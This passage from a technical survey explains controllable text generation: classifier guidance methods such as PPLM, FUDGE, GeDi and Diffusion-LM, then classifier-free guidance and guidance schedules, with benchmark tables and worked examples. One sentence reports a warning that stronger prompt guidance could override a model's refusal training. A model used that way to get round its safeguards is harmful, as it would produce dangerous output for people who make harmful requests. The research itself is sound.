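|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
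| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The gradients clearly helped with topics. For sentiment, they did no better than choosing among ordinary samples, and they made the text much less fluent. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 often writes a negative passage by chance, so there is usually one to choose, while a passage about space is rare. Combining the two methods worked best, but each row of sentiment results comes from only 90 samples.

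In separate comparisons, the combined method roughly matched CTRL, the large model trained with control codes. Its samples were on topic 56.0 percent of the time, against 50.0 percent for CTRL, and had the right sentiment 70.0 percent of the time, against 76.7 percent for CTRL. The researchers also reversed the gradients to reduce toxicity. When GPT-2 was given trigger phrases that other researchers had built to provoke racist output, 63.6 percent of its samples were toxic. Steering cut this to 4.6 percent.

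### Reweighting the next token without gradients

Dathathri and colleagues' method also outperformed a baseline that directly raised the probabilities of suitable tokens, and they concluded that changing hidden states is more effective than reweighting the output. That baseline considered only whether the next token fitted the attribute. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) showed that reweighting can work well if the classifier instead predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute.

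FUDGE multiplies the language model's probabilities by a classifier's, token by token, as in the earlier example with "dry" and "tender". To save time, it does this only for the 200 most likely tokens at each step. It needs the language model's output scores but not its hidden states.

An ordinary sentiment classifier is unreliable on unfinished text because it was trained on complete reviews. It might score "The chicken was dry" as very negative even though the next words could be "but the tart was superb". Yang and Klein therefore trained their classifier on the beginnings of each labelled text, cut off after every token, and gave each beginning the label of the full text. If the full review is positive, "The chicken was dry" also counts as a positive example. Across many reviews, the classifier learns how often texts that start in a given way have the attribute.

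This changes which words the method chooses. When the topic was space, FUDGE generated "a mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the topic's word list, but it made a later mention of Earth, which was on the list, more likely. In a poetry test, the model had to complete a Shakespeare couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables it generated "pretty", which left the tenth syllable for "clear".

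Yang and Klein ran three tests:

- For couplets, FUDGE met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44 percent of 154 cases. A GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task managed 21 percent and PPLM none.
- For topics, annotators found 74 percent of FUDGE's samples on topic, against 45 percent for PPLM, with average fluency ratings of 4.16 and 4.05. The PPLM figure is for single samples and is close to the 46.9 percent that Dathathri and colleagues had measured, so the comparison looks fair. The 420 samples took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours.
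- For formality, FUDGE steered a model that translates informal Spanish into English. An automatic formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and overlap with reference translations (BLEU) rose from 16.98 to 17.96. Translating first and then applying a separate style transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87.

The translation test is the closest to our task of rewriting a restaurant review, because the Spanish sentence determines what the output should mean. FUDGE kept that meaning but made the text only slightly more formal, while the style transfer model made the text much more formal but didn't keep the meaning.

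Running a classifier on every candidate token is expensive. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a small language model as the classifier. They trained it on labelled text so that it could predict the next token under either label, such as "positive" or "negative". Two predictions, one under each label, are then enough to score the whole vocabulary. In simplified form, with both labels equally common and the earlier tokens left out, the score is

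p(positive | token) = p(token | positive) / (p(token | positive) + p(token | negative))

Suppose a small model trained on film reviews gives "tender" a probability of 6 percent under the positive label and 1 percent under the negative one. The score for "tender" is then 6/(6 + 1), or about 0.86. If the model gives "cinematic" a probability of 10 percent under both labels, its score is 0.5. Because the score compares the two labels, it reflects a word's sentiment rather than how common the word is in film reviews. The program multiplies the large model's token probabilities by these scores, after raising the scores to a power above 1 to strengthen the effect.

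Krause and colleagues tested this by using a 345-million-parameter model to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as it continued 50 passages from books. Annotators rated the continuations from 1 to 5 on how positive and how book-like they were.

| | Positivity, steered positive | Positivity, steered negative | Book-like (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 3.65 | 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 |
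| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 |
| Small film-review model writing by itself | 3.36 | 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 |

Unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.18 for positivity and 4.18 for being book-like. When the small model wrote the text, annotators judged that more than 60 percent of its output resembled film reviews. When it only guided generation, the text took on the sentiment but little of the film-review language. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 alone and 3.116 for PPLM with ten updates. It also reduced the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17, on a scale from 1 to 3, without making the language worse.

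### Guiding every word vector at once

Left-to-right methods cannot go back to repair an early word. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, built a diffusion model for text that can. It doesn't hide tokens behind masks. It represents each word as a list of numbers and learns to remove random noise from those numbers, which gives the classifier something continuous to push on. Generation works as follows:

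1. The program fills 64 word positions with random vectors.
2. The model predicts a slightly less noisy set of vectors, x_{t−1}, from the current set, x_t.
3. The program takes three gradient steps on x_{t−1} to increase λ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) + log p(a | x_{t−1}).
4. It repeats the previous two steps until almost no noise remains, which takes 200 rounds in the restaurant experiments.
5. It replaces each vector with the word that the vector most probably represents.

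The first term in step 3 rewards vectors that are likely under the diffusion model, and λ sets the weight of fluency relative to control. Earlier guided diffusion methods followed the classifier's gradient without this term, but Li and colleagues found that fluent text depended on it.

The experiment used a model with 80 million parameters, trained on 50,000 short restaurant reviews. One task was to mention a given fact, such as Japanese food or a five-star rating. The others specified the sentence's grammar or length. The table shows success rates in percent, except in the syntax tree column, which gives F1, a score out of 100 for how well two trees match. "Fine-tuned" is a GPT-2 model trained separately for each task.

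| | Given fact | Parts of speech | Syntax tree | Phrase at a set position | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 9.9 | – | – | – | – |
| FUDGE | 69.9 | 27.0 | 17.9 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| Diffusion-LM | 81.2 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 99.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 89.9 | 93.0 | 76.4 | 54.4 | 100.0 |

Diffusion-LM's text was also more fluent than FUDGE's on every task except the syntax tree, as measured by a separate GPT-2 model. Diffusion-LM sets the length without a classifier, so the length result isn't evidence about classifiers.

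The large gap on grammar comes from how the methods handle mistakes. Once FUDGE has written one wrong part of speech, its classifier gives every continuation a low probability and can no longer guide the choice of the next word. Diffusion-LM adjusts the whole sentence at once. In one sample, it wrote a phrase that was one word too long for the required tree, then left out a conjunction so that the rest of the sentence still matched. Li and colleagues believe that noisy early steps let the classifier shape the whole sentence, while later steps settle individual words.

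A program can check most of the answers to these tasks exactly, without relying on another sentiment classifier. But none of the tasks tests tone or formality, and the reviews use a narrow range of language. Diffusion-LM was also worse than a comparable left-to-right model at predicting text, and seven times slower at generating it. With control added, it took 1.5 times as long as FUDGE but was 60 times faster than PPLM.

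### Guiding a plan for the text

Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, tried to keep the fluency of left-to-right models by using diffusion only to set the rough content of the text. A diffusion model first generates a latent vector for the next passage, called a semantic proposal, and a left-to-right model then writes the passage from it.

1. A sentence encoder turns the opening of the text into a vector of 768 numbers.
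2. Starting from random noise, a diffusion model generates a vector of the same size for a likely continuation of that opening.
3. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished vector will be. A logistic regression computes the probability of the attribute from this estimate, and its gradient shifts the noisy vector.
4. A small network converts the finished vector into eight artificial tokens.
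5. The left-to-right model receives the opening and the artificial tokens, and writes the continuation.

To control a new attribute, a developer only has to train another logistic regression. The left-to-right model has learned to write from slightly noisy vectors, so it can correct small errors in the proposal, but it may also remove part of the control. Even without steering, the text follows the proposal only loosely. Lovelace and colleagues encoded the unsteered output again and measured its similarity to the proposal, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical vectors 100. The similarity was 58.5, versus 36.7 when they replaced the proposal with pure noise.

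The researchers tested the system's toxicity control on 5,000 neutral openings and its sentiment control on another 5,000, generating 25 continuations of each. They report that its text was less toxic, more fluent and more diverse than that of every baseline, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, a method that reweights tokens with small fine-tuned language models. Sentiment control at modest strengths did not reduce fluency and reduced diversity only slightly, while stronger guidance reduced diversity further. All measurements were automatic, and the attribute scores came from other classifiers.

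The proposal takes the same time however long the passage is, so the method adds proportionally less time to longer texts. It took 7.4 times as long as unsteered GPT-2 to generate 32 tokens and 1.7 times as long to generate 256. GeDi took 2.9 times as long as GPT-2, DExperts 3.6 times and PPLM 270 times.

### What a classifier can infer from noise

A partly denoised vector is as much of a problem for a classifier as a half-written sentence. For example, the sentiment number z₁ from the earlier example can be mixed with a random number ε from the same bell curve, so that the classifier receives 0.316 · z₁ + 0.949 · ε and only a tenth of the variance comes from the review. If the result is 2, the classifier with weights (2, 0), applied directly to this number, gives a 98 percent probability that the review is positive. But most of the 2 is probably noise. The best estimate of z₁ is only 0.63,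 for which the classifier gives 78 percent. The correct probability, averaged over all the values of z₁ that could have produced the 2, is 69 percent.

Li and colleagues solved this by training their classifiers on noisy vectors, so the classifiers learn the averaged answer directly. *Generative Models* describes the same method for classifier guidance in general. The method requires a new classifier for every diffusion model, since each model has its own latent space and its own way of adding noise.

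Lovelace and colleagues trained their classifier on clean vectors and applied it to the estimate of the finished vector, which corresponds to the 78 percent in the example. Because the classifier's result can be overconfident early on, they combined its results for 32 points scattered around the estimate. The scatter was wide at first and narrowed as the noise disappeared. Another diffusion model, SSD-LM, avoids the difficulty by working with the vocabulary itself instead of a learned latent space. According to the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), this allows it to use existing text classifiers without adapting them.

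### Higher scores without better text

A classifier that copes with noise can still steer generation in the wrong direction. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) tested guidance on tasks where the output had to match an exact pattern, including JSON, a strict format for structured data. It used PLAID, a continuous diffusion model, with three classifiers, one of which could use all of the model's internal numbers. The classifiers were fairly good, scoring a valid example above an invalid one between 74 and 81 percent of the time.

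With the best classifier, guidance raised the average score from 0.4 to 0.6 but did not significantly increase the number of valid outputs. None of the JSON outputs was valid. A single missing bracket makes a JSON document invalid, but a classifier can give it nearly the same score as a correct one. Following the gradient made the outputs more similar to valid ones without fixing the errors.

Sentiment tolerates small errors better, since one misplaced word seldom turns praise into complaint. But the score can still fail to match the text for another reason. A classifier learns from text that people or models produced, so its training doesn't determine how it should score vectors unlike those from such text. Gradient steps increase the score even when that leads to these unfamiliar vectors. This is why Dathathri and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, needed explicit terms for fluency.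 Those terms keep the text plausible, but they can't correct a classifier that rewards the wrong property, as the one with weights (2, 1) rewarded talk about food.

### Classifier control since 2025

The closest recent successor to Lovelace and colleagues' system is *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), which also combines left-to-right writing with a plan made by latent diffusion. It replaces their logistic regression with a small neural network. In tests on negative sentiment and toxicity, it balanced control and fluency better than DExperts across a range of guidance strengths. It could remove nearly all positive sentiment while keeping perplexity below that of GPT-2 Large. The text's vocabulary stayed varied under strong guidance, where Lovelace and colleagues had seen diversity fall.

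This is progress on the trade-off between control and text quality, though the two systems may differ in other ways that affect diversity. The models have changed more than the tests, which still concern sentiment and toxicity and use GPT-2 Large, from 2019, as the reference model. The results don't show whether the method would improve on a current large model.

Most large open diffusion models work with discrete tokens, where a small gradient step has no direct meaning because there is nothing halfway between "dry" and "tender". Kuleshov and colleagues describe a version of classifier guidance for this case. If z_t is the current noisy passage and z_s the next, slightly cleaner one, the guided model uses

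log p_γ(z_s | z_t, a) = γ log p(a | z_s, z_t) + log p(z_s | z_t) + constant

where γ is the guidance strength. For one token this is the same kind of reweighting that FUDGE does, and the constant is easy to find by adding up the results for the whole vocabulary. With ten blanks and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to fill them, so guiding a whole passage requires further approximations. Kuleshov and colleagues find guidance most effective in models that can revise their tokens.

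Many developers now guide generation without a classifier. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes how diffusion language models adopted classifier-free guidance to control output through prompts, after the method had become standard in image generation. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) reports that current continuous models use either classifier-free guidance or autoguidance, which compares a model with a weaker version of itself.

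## How does classifier-free guidance work for text?

Classifier-free guidance runs the generating model twice at each step, once with a condition such as "positive review" and once without it, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Ho and Salimans introduced it for images in 2021. It avoids the need for a separate steering classifier, which developers usually train anew for each attribute, and often for each model, because it must work on half-written or noisy text.

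### Replacing the classifier with a ratio

The derivation starts from the formula for classifier guidance, with the guidance strength now written as g:

p_g(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)^g

Bayes' rule expresses the classifier's factor through two predictions of a language model:

p(a | x) = p(a) · p(x | a) / p(x)

Dropping p(a), which doesn't depend on x, and substituting the rest gives

p_g(x | a) ∝ p(x) · (p(x | a) / p(x))^g = p(x | a)^g · p(x)^(1 − g)

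or, in logarithms,

log p_g(x | a) = g · log p(x | a) + (1 − g) · log p(x) + constant

Here p(x | a) is the conditional prediction, p(x) is the unconditional one, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand side also equals log p(x) + g · (log p(x | a) − log p(x)), plus the constant, which shows the role of g more clearly. Setting g = 0 gives the unconditional prediction, g = 1 gives the conditional one, and values above 1 go beyond it, further away from the unconditional prediction.

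Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The chicken was", and that the condition is a positive review.

| Next token | Unconditional | Conditional | Ratio | Guided, g = 2 | Guided, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 5% | 1% |
| served | 30% | 30% | 1 | 18% | 9% |
| tender | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 77% | 90% |

For "dry" at g = 2, the formula gives 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08. "Served" gets 0.30 and "tender" gets 1.25, and dividing all three by their sum of 1.63 gives the percentages in the table. The weight of "served" stays at 0.30 because it is equally likely with and without the condition, but its share falls to 18 percent because "tender" takes up more of the total.

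The ratio column serves as the classifier. If 30 percent of reviews that begin "The chicken was" are positive, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a positive review is 12 percent after "dry", 30 percent after "served" and 75 percent after "tender". Krause and colleagues' GeDi also scored tokens by comparing predictions under different labels, but it used a second, smaller model. In classifier-free guidance, both predictions come from the model that writes the text.

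For latent vectors, the same substitution replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between two gradients:

∇ log p_g(z | a) = ∇ log p(z) + g · (∇ log p(z | a) − ∇ log p(z))

A left-to-right program normalises the probabilities at every token, dividing by a sum (1.63 in the example) that depends on the words already written. For strengths other than 0 and 1, the probabilities of its texts therefore match the whole-text formula only approximately.

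### Two ways of counting the strength

A strength of 2 means different things in different papers. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) adds λ times the difference to the conditional prediction, so its λ equals g − 1. In the restaurant example, λ = 2 gives "tender" a probability of 90 percent, compared with 77 percent for g = 2.

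Many papers write w for g − 1, but *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) uses w for g itself. A reader can tell which convention a paper uses from the value that leaves the conditional prediction unchanged, which is 1 for g and 0 for g − 1. All strengths below are values of g.

### Getting both predictions from one model

A model trained only with labels doesn't learn to predict without one, so developers hide the label in some training examples. In *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) replaced the label with a blank in 10 percent of training examples. The network learned p(x) from those examples and p(x | a) from the other 90 percent. To generate text, the program runs the network once with the label and once with the blank, then combines the two predictions.

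Ordinary language models can make the unconditional prediction without extra training. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that these models learn from limited stretches of text, so they regularly have to continue a passage without knowing what came before it. A model can continue "The chicken was" with or without "Here is a positive restaurant review" in front of it, and removing that prompt gives the unconditional prediction.

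The program can apply the formula directly to the logits, because they differ from log probabilities only by a number that is the same for every token, and normalising removes it.

### What the first broad tests found

Earlier researchers had used similar contrasts for narrow purposes such as reducing toxicity. In a 2023 paper, Sanchez and colleagues tried the method on a wide range of tasks. The models they used (GPT-2, Pythia and the first LLaMA models) are now old, but their tests remain the most detailed account of what guidance does to text generated from left to right.

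The first tests used standard benchmarks of factual questions, common sense and sentence completion, where the answer is often only a word or two. The unconditional run used only the last token of the prompt. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the final word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 81 percent at a guidance strength of 1.5, beating the record of 77.9 percent held by the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Most of the other benchmarks improved too, but ARC-challenge (school science questions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) showed no consistent gain, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

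When two larger models worked through arithmetic problems step by step, guidance raised the share of solutions that ended in a readable answer. Accuracy rose at low guidance strengths but fell above 1.5. The table shows a drawback of guidance on a programming test with 164 problems, using a model with 350 million parameters. A problem counts as solved if any of the model's attempts works.

| Strength | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
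|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

With one attempt per problem, the best gain was 0.8 percentage points, or little more than one problem. With 100 attempts, the model did worse at every guidance strength above 1. Guidance makes the attempts more alike, so an unusual solution that would have appeared once in 100 attempts no longer appears.

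Sanchez and colleagues also measured this narrowing on about 33,000 prompts. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens have a real chance, fell from 5.4 to 4.7. Lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, also reduces entropy but keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, whereas guidance changed that order.

The paper's best-known claim is that guidance improves a model as much as doubling its parameters. Guidance runs the model twice per token, which takes about twice the computation, so a fair comparison is with an unguided model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on five of nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two of the others, and the larger model did better on the remaining two. Their strict significance threshold (p = 0.01) makes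 a real difference easier to miss, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal, but it does suggest that guidance is a reasonable use of the extra computation.

A smaller model with guidance may use more or less memory than a larger model without it, depending on the length of the text. The smaller model has fewer parameters to store, but guidance doubles the keys and values that the program keeps for earlier tokens, and these take up a lot of space in long texts.

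Sanchez and colleagues devote only a small part of their paper to sentiment. They used the prompt "That was a good movie!" to make GPT-2 write positively and "Don't be mean" to make it less toxic. They compared this with FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method of reweighting tokens with a classifier. According to a separate classifier, the prompt raised the likelihood of positive sentiment by 0.312, and FUDGE raised it by 0.065. For non-toxic text, the gains were 0.523 with the prompt and 0.045 with FUDGE. They report that FUDGE ran 100 times slower.

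The gap is large, but the comparison may have been unfair to FUDGE. It used ready-made classifiers, whereas Yang and Klein trained theirs on unfinished texts so that it could predict what the finished text would be like.

Sanchez and colleagues argue that the language model should do better than a separate classifier, because the classifier has learned from different texts and its judgements may not suit what the language model writes. They concede that classifier-free guidance depends on someone writing a prompt. For an attribute that is easy to label but hard to describe, a classifier may work better.

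### Contrasting two prompts

The starting point doesn't have to be a prediction without any prompt. It can be the prediction under a negative prompt, a description of what the text should move away from. If c is the wanted prompt and n the negative one, the guided prediction is

log p_g(x | c, n) = log p(x | n) + g · (log p(x | c) − log p(x | n)) + constant

Image generators use guidance with negative prompts such as "low resolution". For text, Sanchez and colleagues used it to make chatbots follow their system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Their negative prompt was the default instruction to "write an appropriate response". The wanted prompt replaced "appropriate" with another word, such as "sad". Whatever the two instructions have in common affects both predictions, so the subtraction should cancel most of it and leave the effect of "sad".

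They tested this on GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, using random combinations of 25 system prompts and 46 user questions. For each combination, the chatbot wrote one answer without guidance and one with guidance at a random strength from 1 to 6. Volunteers compared the two answers without knowing which was which, and judged separately which one followed the system prompt better and which one answered the user's question better.

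At a strength of 3, the volunteers preferred the guided answer 75 percent of the time for following the system prompt and 52 percent of the time for answering the question, so the added tone did not seem to make the answers less relevant. Higher strengths did worse on the system prompt. The best strength is uncertain because the study had 611 votes from 71 people, or about 100 votes per strength if the votes were evenly spread. Still, the test is closer to controlling tone than any of the benchmarks, and people rather than a classifier judged the results.

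Sanchez and colleagues warn that classifier-free guidance could be misused, because making a model follow its prompt more closely may also override its training to refuse harmful requests.

### Use in left-to-right models today

Hugging Face's software and llama.cpp, two popular open-source tools for running language models, adopted classifier-free guidance, so it is easy to try. But in May 2026, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues wrote that it was not widely adopted for generating text with large language models. They added that it does not reliably improve the results in models that take both pictures and text.

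They also describe a difficulty that hardly arose with older models. A model trained to follow instructions normally receives one, so deleting the prompt gives it an unfamiliar kind of input. Someone has to write a negative prompt instead, and the choice of prompt affects the results. For reasoning problems, they tried both a generic instruction to answer the question and the original question followed by a request for a wrong answer. The second worked better.

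Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues themselves use the contrast in training. Reinforcement learning commonly rewards or penalises an answer as a whole, although some of its words matter much more than others. They compare the model's predictions under the two prompts at each token and give more of the reward or penalty to tokens where the predictions differ most. After training, the model generates text in the ordinary way, with a single run per token. They report better results than two standard training methods, both in generating images and reasoning about pictures.

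### Guiding masked and noisy passages

Classifier-free guidance is more established in diffusion language models, where Kuleshov and colleagues describe it as one of the two popular ways to control the models. Continuous models can use the gradient formula, but masked models need a version for discrete tokens.

Schiff and colleagues derived one. With z_t and z_s again standing for the current passage and the next one, the program computes at each position ℓ

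p_g(z_s^ℓ | z_t, a) = p(z_s^ℓ | z_t, a)^g · p(z_s^ℓ | z_t)^(1 − g) / Z_ℓ

where Z_ℓ is the sum over the vocabulary that makes the probabilities add up to one. The three-token example is this calculation for a single blank.

Classifier-free guidance avoids the approximations that classifier guidance needs when there are many blanks. Within one step, a diffusion model predicts each position separately, given the current passage, so the guided prediction can also be computed separately for each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten blanks require ten sums of 50,000 terms. Words chosen in one step influence only those chosen in later steps.

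Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, reached a closely related formula by treating time as continuous. Their models work with rates, which set how soon each token changes and what it changes into. If R(x, x̃) is the rate of change from passage x to passage x̃, the guided rate is

R_g(x, x̃ | a) = R(x, x̃ | a)^g · R(x, x̃)^(1 − g)

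In continuous time, two tokens never change at the same moment, so the program only has to consider passages that differ from the current one in a single position. There are about 500,000 of these for ten positions and the same vocabulary. The formula can also change the rates' total. In the restaurant example, the guided rates at g = 2 add up to 1.63 times the unguided total, so guidance tends to fill the blank sooner as well as change the word that fills it.

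Neither team tested its formula on the sentiment or style of text. Schiff and colleagues trained models on Amazon reviews and other English text, but measured only how well the models predicted that text. Nisonoff and colleagues worked with molecules, DNA, proteins and images, and suggested controllable text generation for future research.

The DNA experiment by Schiff and colleagues is still useful because it compares guidance across types of model. Each model had to generate a sequence of 32,768 DNA letters for a given species, one of ten. One classifier checked whether the sequence fitted the species, and the result is given as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Another classifier had to distinguish generated sequences from real ones, and its score ranges from 0.5, no better than guessing, to 1, always right. Each cell gives the species score, then the detection score.

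| Strength | Left-to-right | Masked diffusion | Uniform-noise diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.74 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.87 |

Only the uniform-noise models, which start from random tokens and keep revising them, matched the species better each time the guidance strength increased. But their sequences also became much easier to tell from real DNA, so stronger control involved a trade-off here as well. For the left-to-right model, guidance above 1 made both scores worse. These were small models with fewer than five million parameters, and DNA has no tone or sentiment, so we can't use these results to predict how guidance would affect a restaurant review.

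*Non-Markovian Discrete Diffusion with Causal Language Models* (2025) used 3.6 million Amazon reviews, labelled positive or negative, to test classifier-free guidance in a diffusion model. Each label became a short prompt at the start of the review. A sentiment classifier evaluated the generated reviews. Without guidance, the diffusion model did about as well as a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same reviews. Guidance brought its reviews closer to the requested sentiment.

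This model can also keep any part of the text fixed, such as the title or a passage in the middle, and write the rest around it. In our restaurant review, the sentence about the roast chicken and the lemon tart could stay the same while guidance changes the verdict. However, the label only separates good reviews from bad ones, so this is weak evidence that guidance can control finer attributes such as formality.

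*The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (Deschenaux, Gulcehre and Sahoo, 2026) still gives the formula in the same form and credits it to both teams.

### What a person can still inspect

A developer can sometimes find a fault in a small classifier before generating any text. In the earlier example, the weights (2, 1) show that the classifier treats mentions of food as a sign of a positive review. Classifier-free guidance has no such list of weights to inspect, because its implied classifier is a ratio of two predictions from a network with millions or billions of parameters.

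The ratio may not correspond to any possible classifier. If half of all reviews that begin "The chicken was" were positive, the ratio of 2.5 for "tender" would imply that a review beginning "The chicken was tender" had a 125 percent chance of being positive. The model's two predictions would then be inconsistent with each other, but the formula would still use them.

A developer can inspect the ratio one token at a time. For the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", Sanchez and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary at each step by how much guidance favoured each token. After a full stop, the top tokens were forms of "dragon". After "It", they were verbs such as "swoop" and "circled", and after "Notre Dame" they included "Cathedral". Tokens such as "1913" and "Queensland" came near the bottom. These lists make sense for this prompt, but the steering direction changes with the prompt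 and the text so far, so a developer can't check it once and then trust it for other texts.

Guidance can also exaggerate an existing link between attributes, such as one between positive sentiment and a casual tone. Suppose a review can open with either a casual "So" or a formal "Upon", and the model gives "So" a probability of 40 percent in general and 60 percent for positive reviews. Guidance toward positive sentiment at g = 2 raises the probability of "So" to 77 percent. The guided reviews would then be more casual than the positive reviews the model learned from, even though the guidance targeted only sentiment.

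A well-chosen negative prompt might prevent this. Contrasting "a formal positive review" with "a formal negative review" should cancel much of the formality and leave the sentiment, and a person can see the intended contrast by reading the two prompts. But a prompt may change more in the model's output than its wording suggests. In an example from Sanchez and colleagues, GPT4All was told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The ordinary answer was dry and mentioned Facebook and the 2016 US presidential election. The quoted part of the answer with a guidance strength of 5 was full of exclamations, mentioned neither Facebook nor the election, and added that the company was "essentially hacking people's brains".

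## How strongly and for how long should guidance be applied?

Developers who use classifier-free guidance in masked diffusion models commonly choose one strength and apply it at every step. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a lower strength, or guidance for only part of the process, often works as well or better.

### The trade-off as strength rises

Kuleshov and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with molecules. A model may generate natural-looking molecules that don't bind to their target, but guiding it strongly towards binding can produce unnatural-looking molecules that nobody could synthesise. Stronger guidance can also reduce diversity. For images, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) reports that it can change a picture's style and layout and make different samples look alike.

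Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured the effect on text using LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, at strengths g from 1 (the ordinary response to the prompt) to 5. They define strength as w = g − 1. The table shows how many texts a classifier judged positive in one task and how many contained all ten required words in another. The perplexity figures come from GPT-2, and lower is better.

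| Strength g | Positive | Perplexity | All ten words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 84 | 38% | 40 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 31 | 64% | 32 |
| 2 | 65% | 36 | 69% | 37 |
| 2.5 | 64% | 46 | 71% | 45 |
| 3 | 64% | 53 | 73% | 51 |
| 4 | 62% | 70 | 68% | 81 |
| 5 | 58% | 132 | 63% | 128 |

To choose a strength, a developer can plot each setting's success against its perplexity. A setting is worth considering only if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The settings that pass this test form the curve of best trade-offs, or Pareto front.

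For the ten words, there is a trade-off between success and fluency at guidance strengths from 1.5 to 3, so the best setting depends on how much the developer values fluency. Above 3, both get worse. For sentiment, there is no trade-off, because a strength of 1.5 gives both the highest success and the lowest perplexity.

These figures don't measure diversity, which matters because repetitive text can have low perplexity. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* describes models that repeat phrases early in training and get very low perplexity as a result. The paper therefore plots perplexity against entropy, which is low when a text reuses the same few tokens. One method is clearly better than another only if it has lower perplexity at the same entropy.

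### Four kinds of prompt

An average over many prompts can hide opposite effects on individual ones. Zhou and colleagues used 200 prompts for each of 13 tasks, which included using required words, staying within length limits, expressing positive sentiment and avoiding commas. The model filled 64 blanks in 64 steps and wrote 24 texts per prompt at each of nine guidance strengths. A classifier checked sentiment, and a program checked the other requirements. The researchers then sorted the prompts by how guidance affected the results.

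| Kind of prompt | Test | All tasks | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without guidance | At least 80% success at g = 1, and little change above it | 23% | 20% |
| Benefits | Gains more than 10 points at its best strength | 62% | 65.5% |
| Suffers harm | Loses more than 10 points at g = 5, with no such gain elsewhere | 9% | 13.5% |
| Fails either way | At most one success at every strength | 4% | 1% |

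The remaining 2 percent fitted none of these descriptions. The share that benefits is probably somewhat overestimated. If a prompt's true chance of success were 50 percent at every strength, the best of eight guided results would still beat the unguided one by more than 10 points more often than not, because 24 texts give a noisy estimate. But the average gains on many tasks are too large for chance to explain.

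Dream-7B, another diffusion model, gave nearly the same overall shares (21, 63, 10 and 3 percent), but the two models differed on individual tasks. For the ban on commas, guidance helped on 90 percent of prompts with LLaDA and 34 percent with Dream, which usually obeyed the ban without guidance.

### Switching guidance off partway

To find out how long guidance was needed, Zhou and colleagues switched it off partway through and checked the finished text. They used w = 2, which is g = 3, and tested each prompt as follows:

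1. The model generates a text with guidance, and the program saves the half-finished passage at seven points, from 5 to 60 percent of the way through.
2. From each saved passage, the model writes 24 endings with guidance and 24 without. The prompt stays in place both times, so "without" means g = 1.
3. The program compares how often the finished texts meet the requirement.

If S(t) is the success rate when guidance stops at step t, and T is the last step, the commitment horizon is

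a* = the earliest t for which S(s) ≥ S(T) − ε at every s ≥ t

where ε is the loss one is willing to accept. The condition covers all later points so that a lucky result at one point can't set the horizon. In practice, the researchers required unguided endings to succeed at least 90 percent of the time and to trail guided ones by no more than 10 points.

They then compared guidance throughout with guidance that stopped at each prompt's horizon. They used half of the endings to set the horizon and the other half to measure success, because using the same endings for both would have made the result look better than it was. If they found no safe stopping point for a prompt, they applied guidance to the end.

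| Task | Guidance throughout | Stopped at the horizon | Prompts with no safe point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 66.6% | 70.8% | 46% |
| Length | 82.1% | 83.7% | 27% |
| Ten required words | 76.2% | 75.0% | 42% |
| No commas | 86.5% | 84.7% | 24% |
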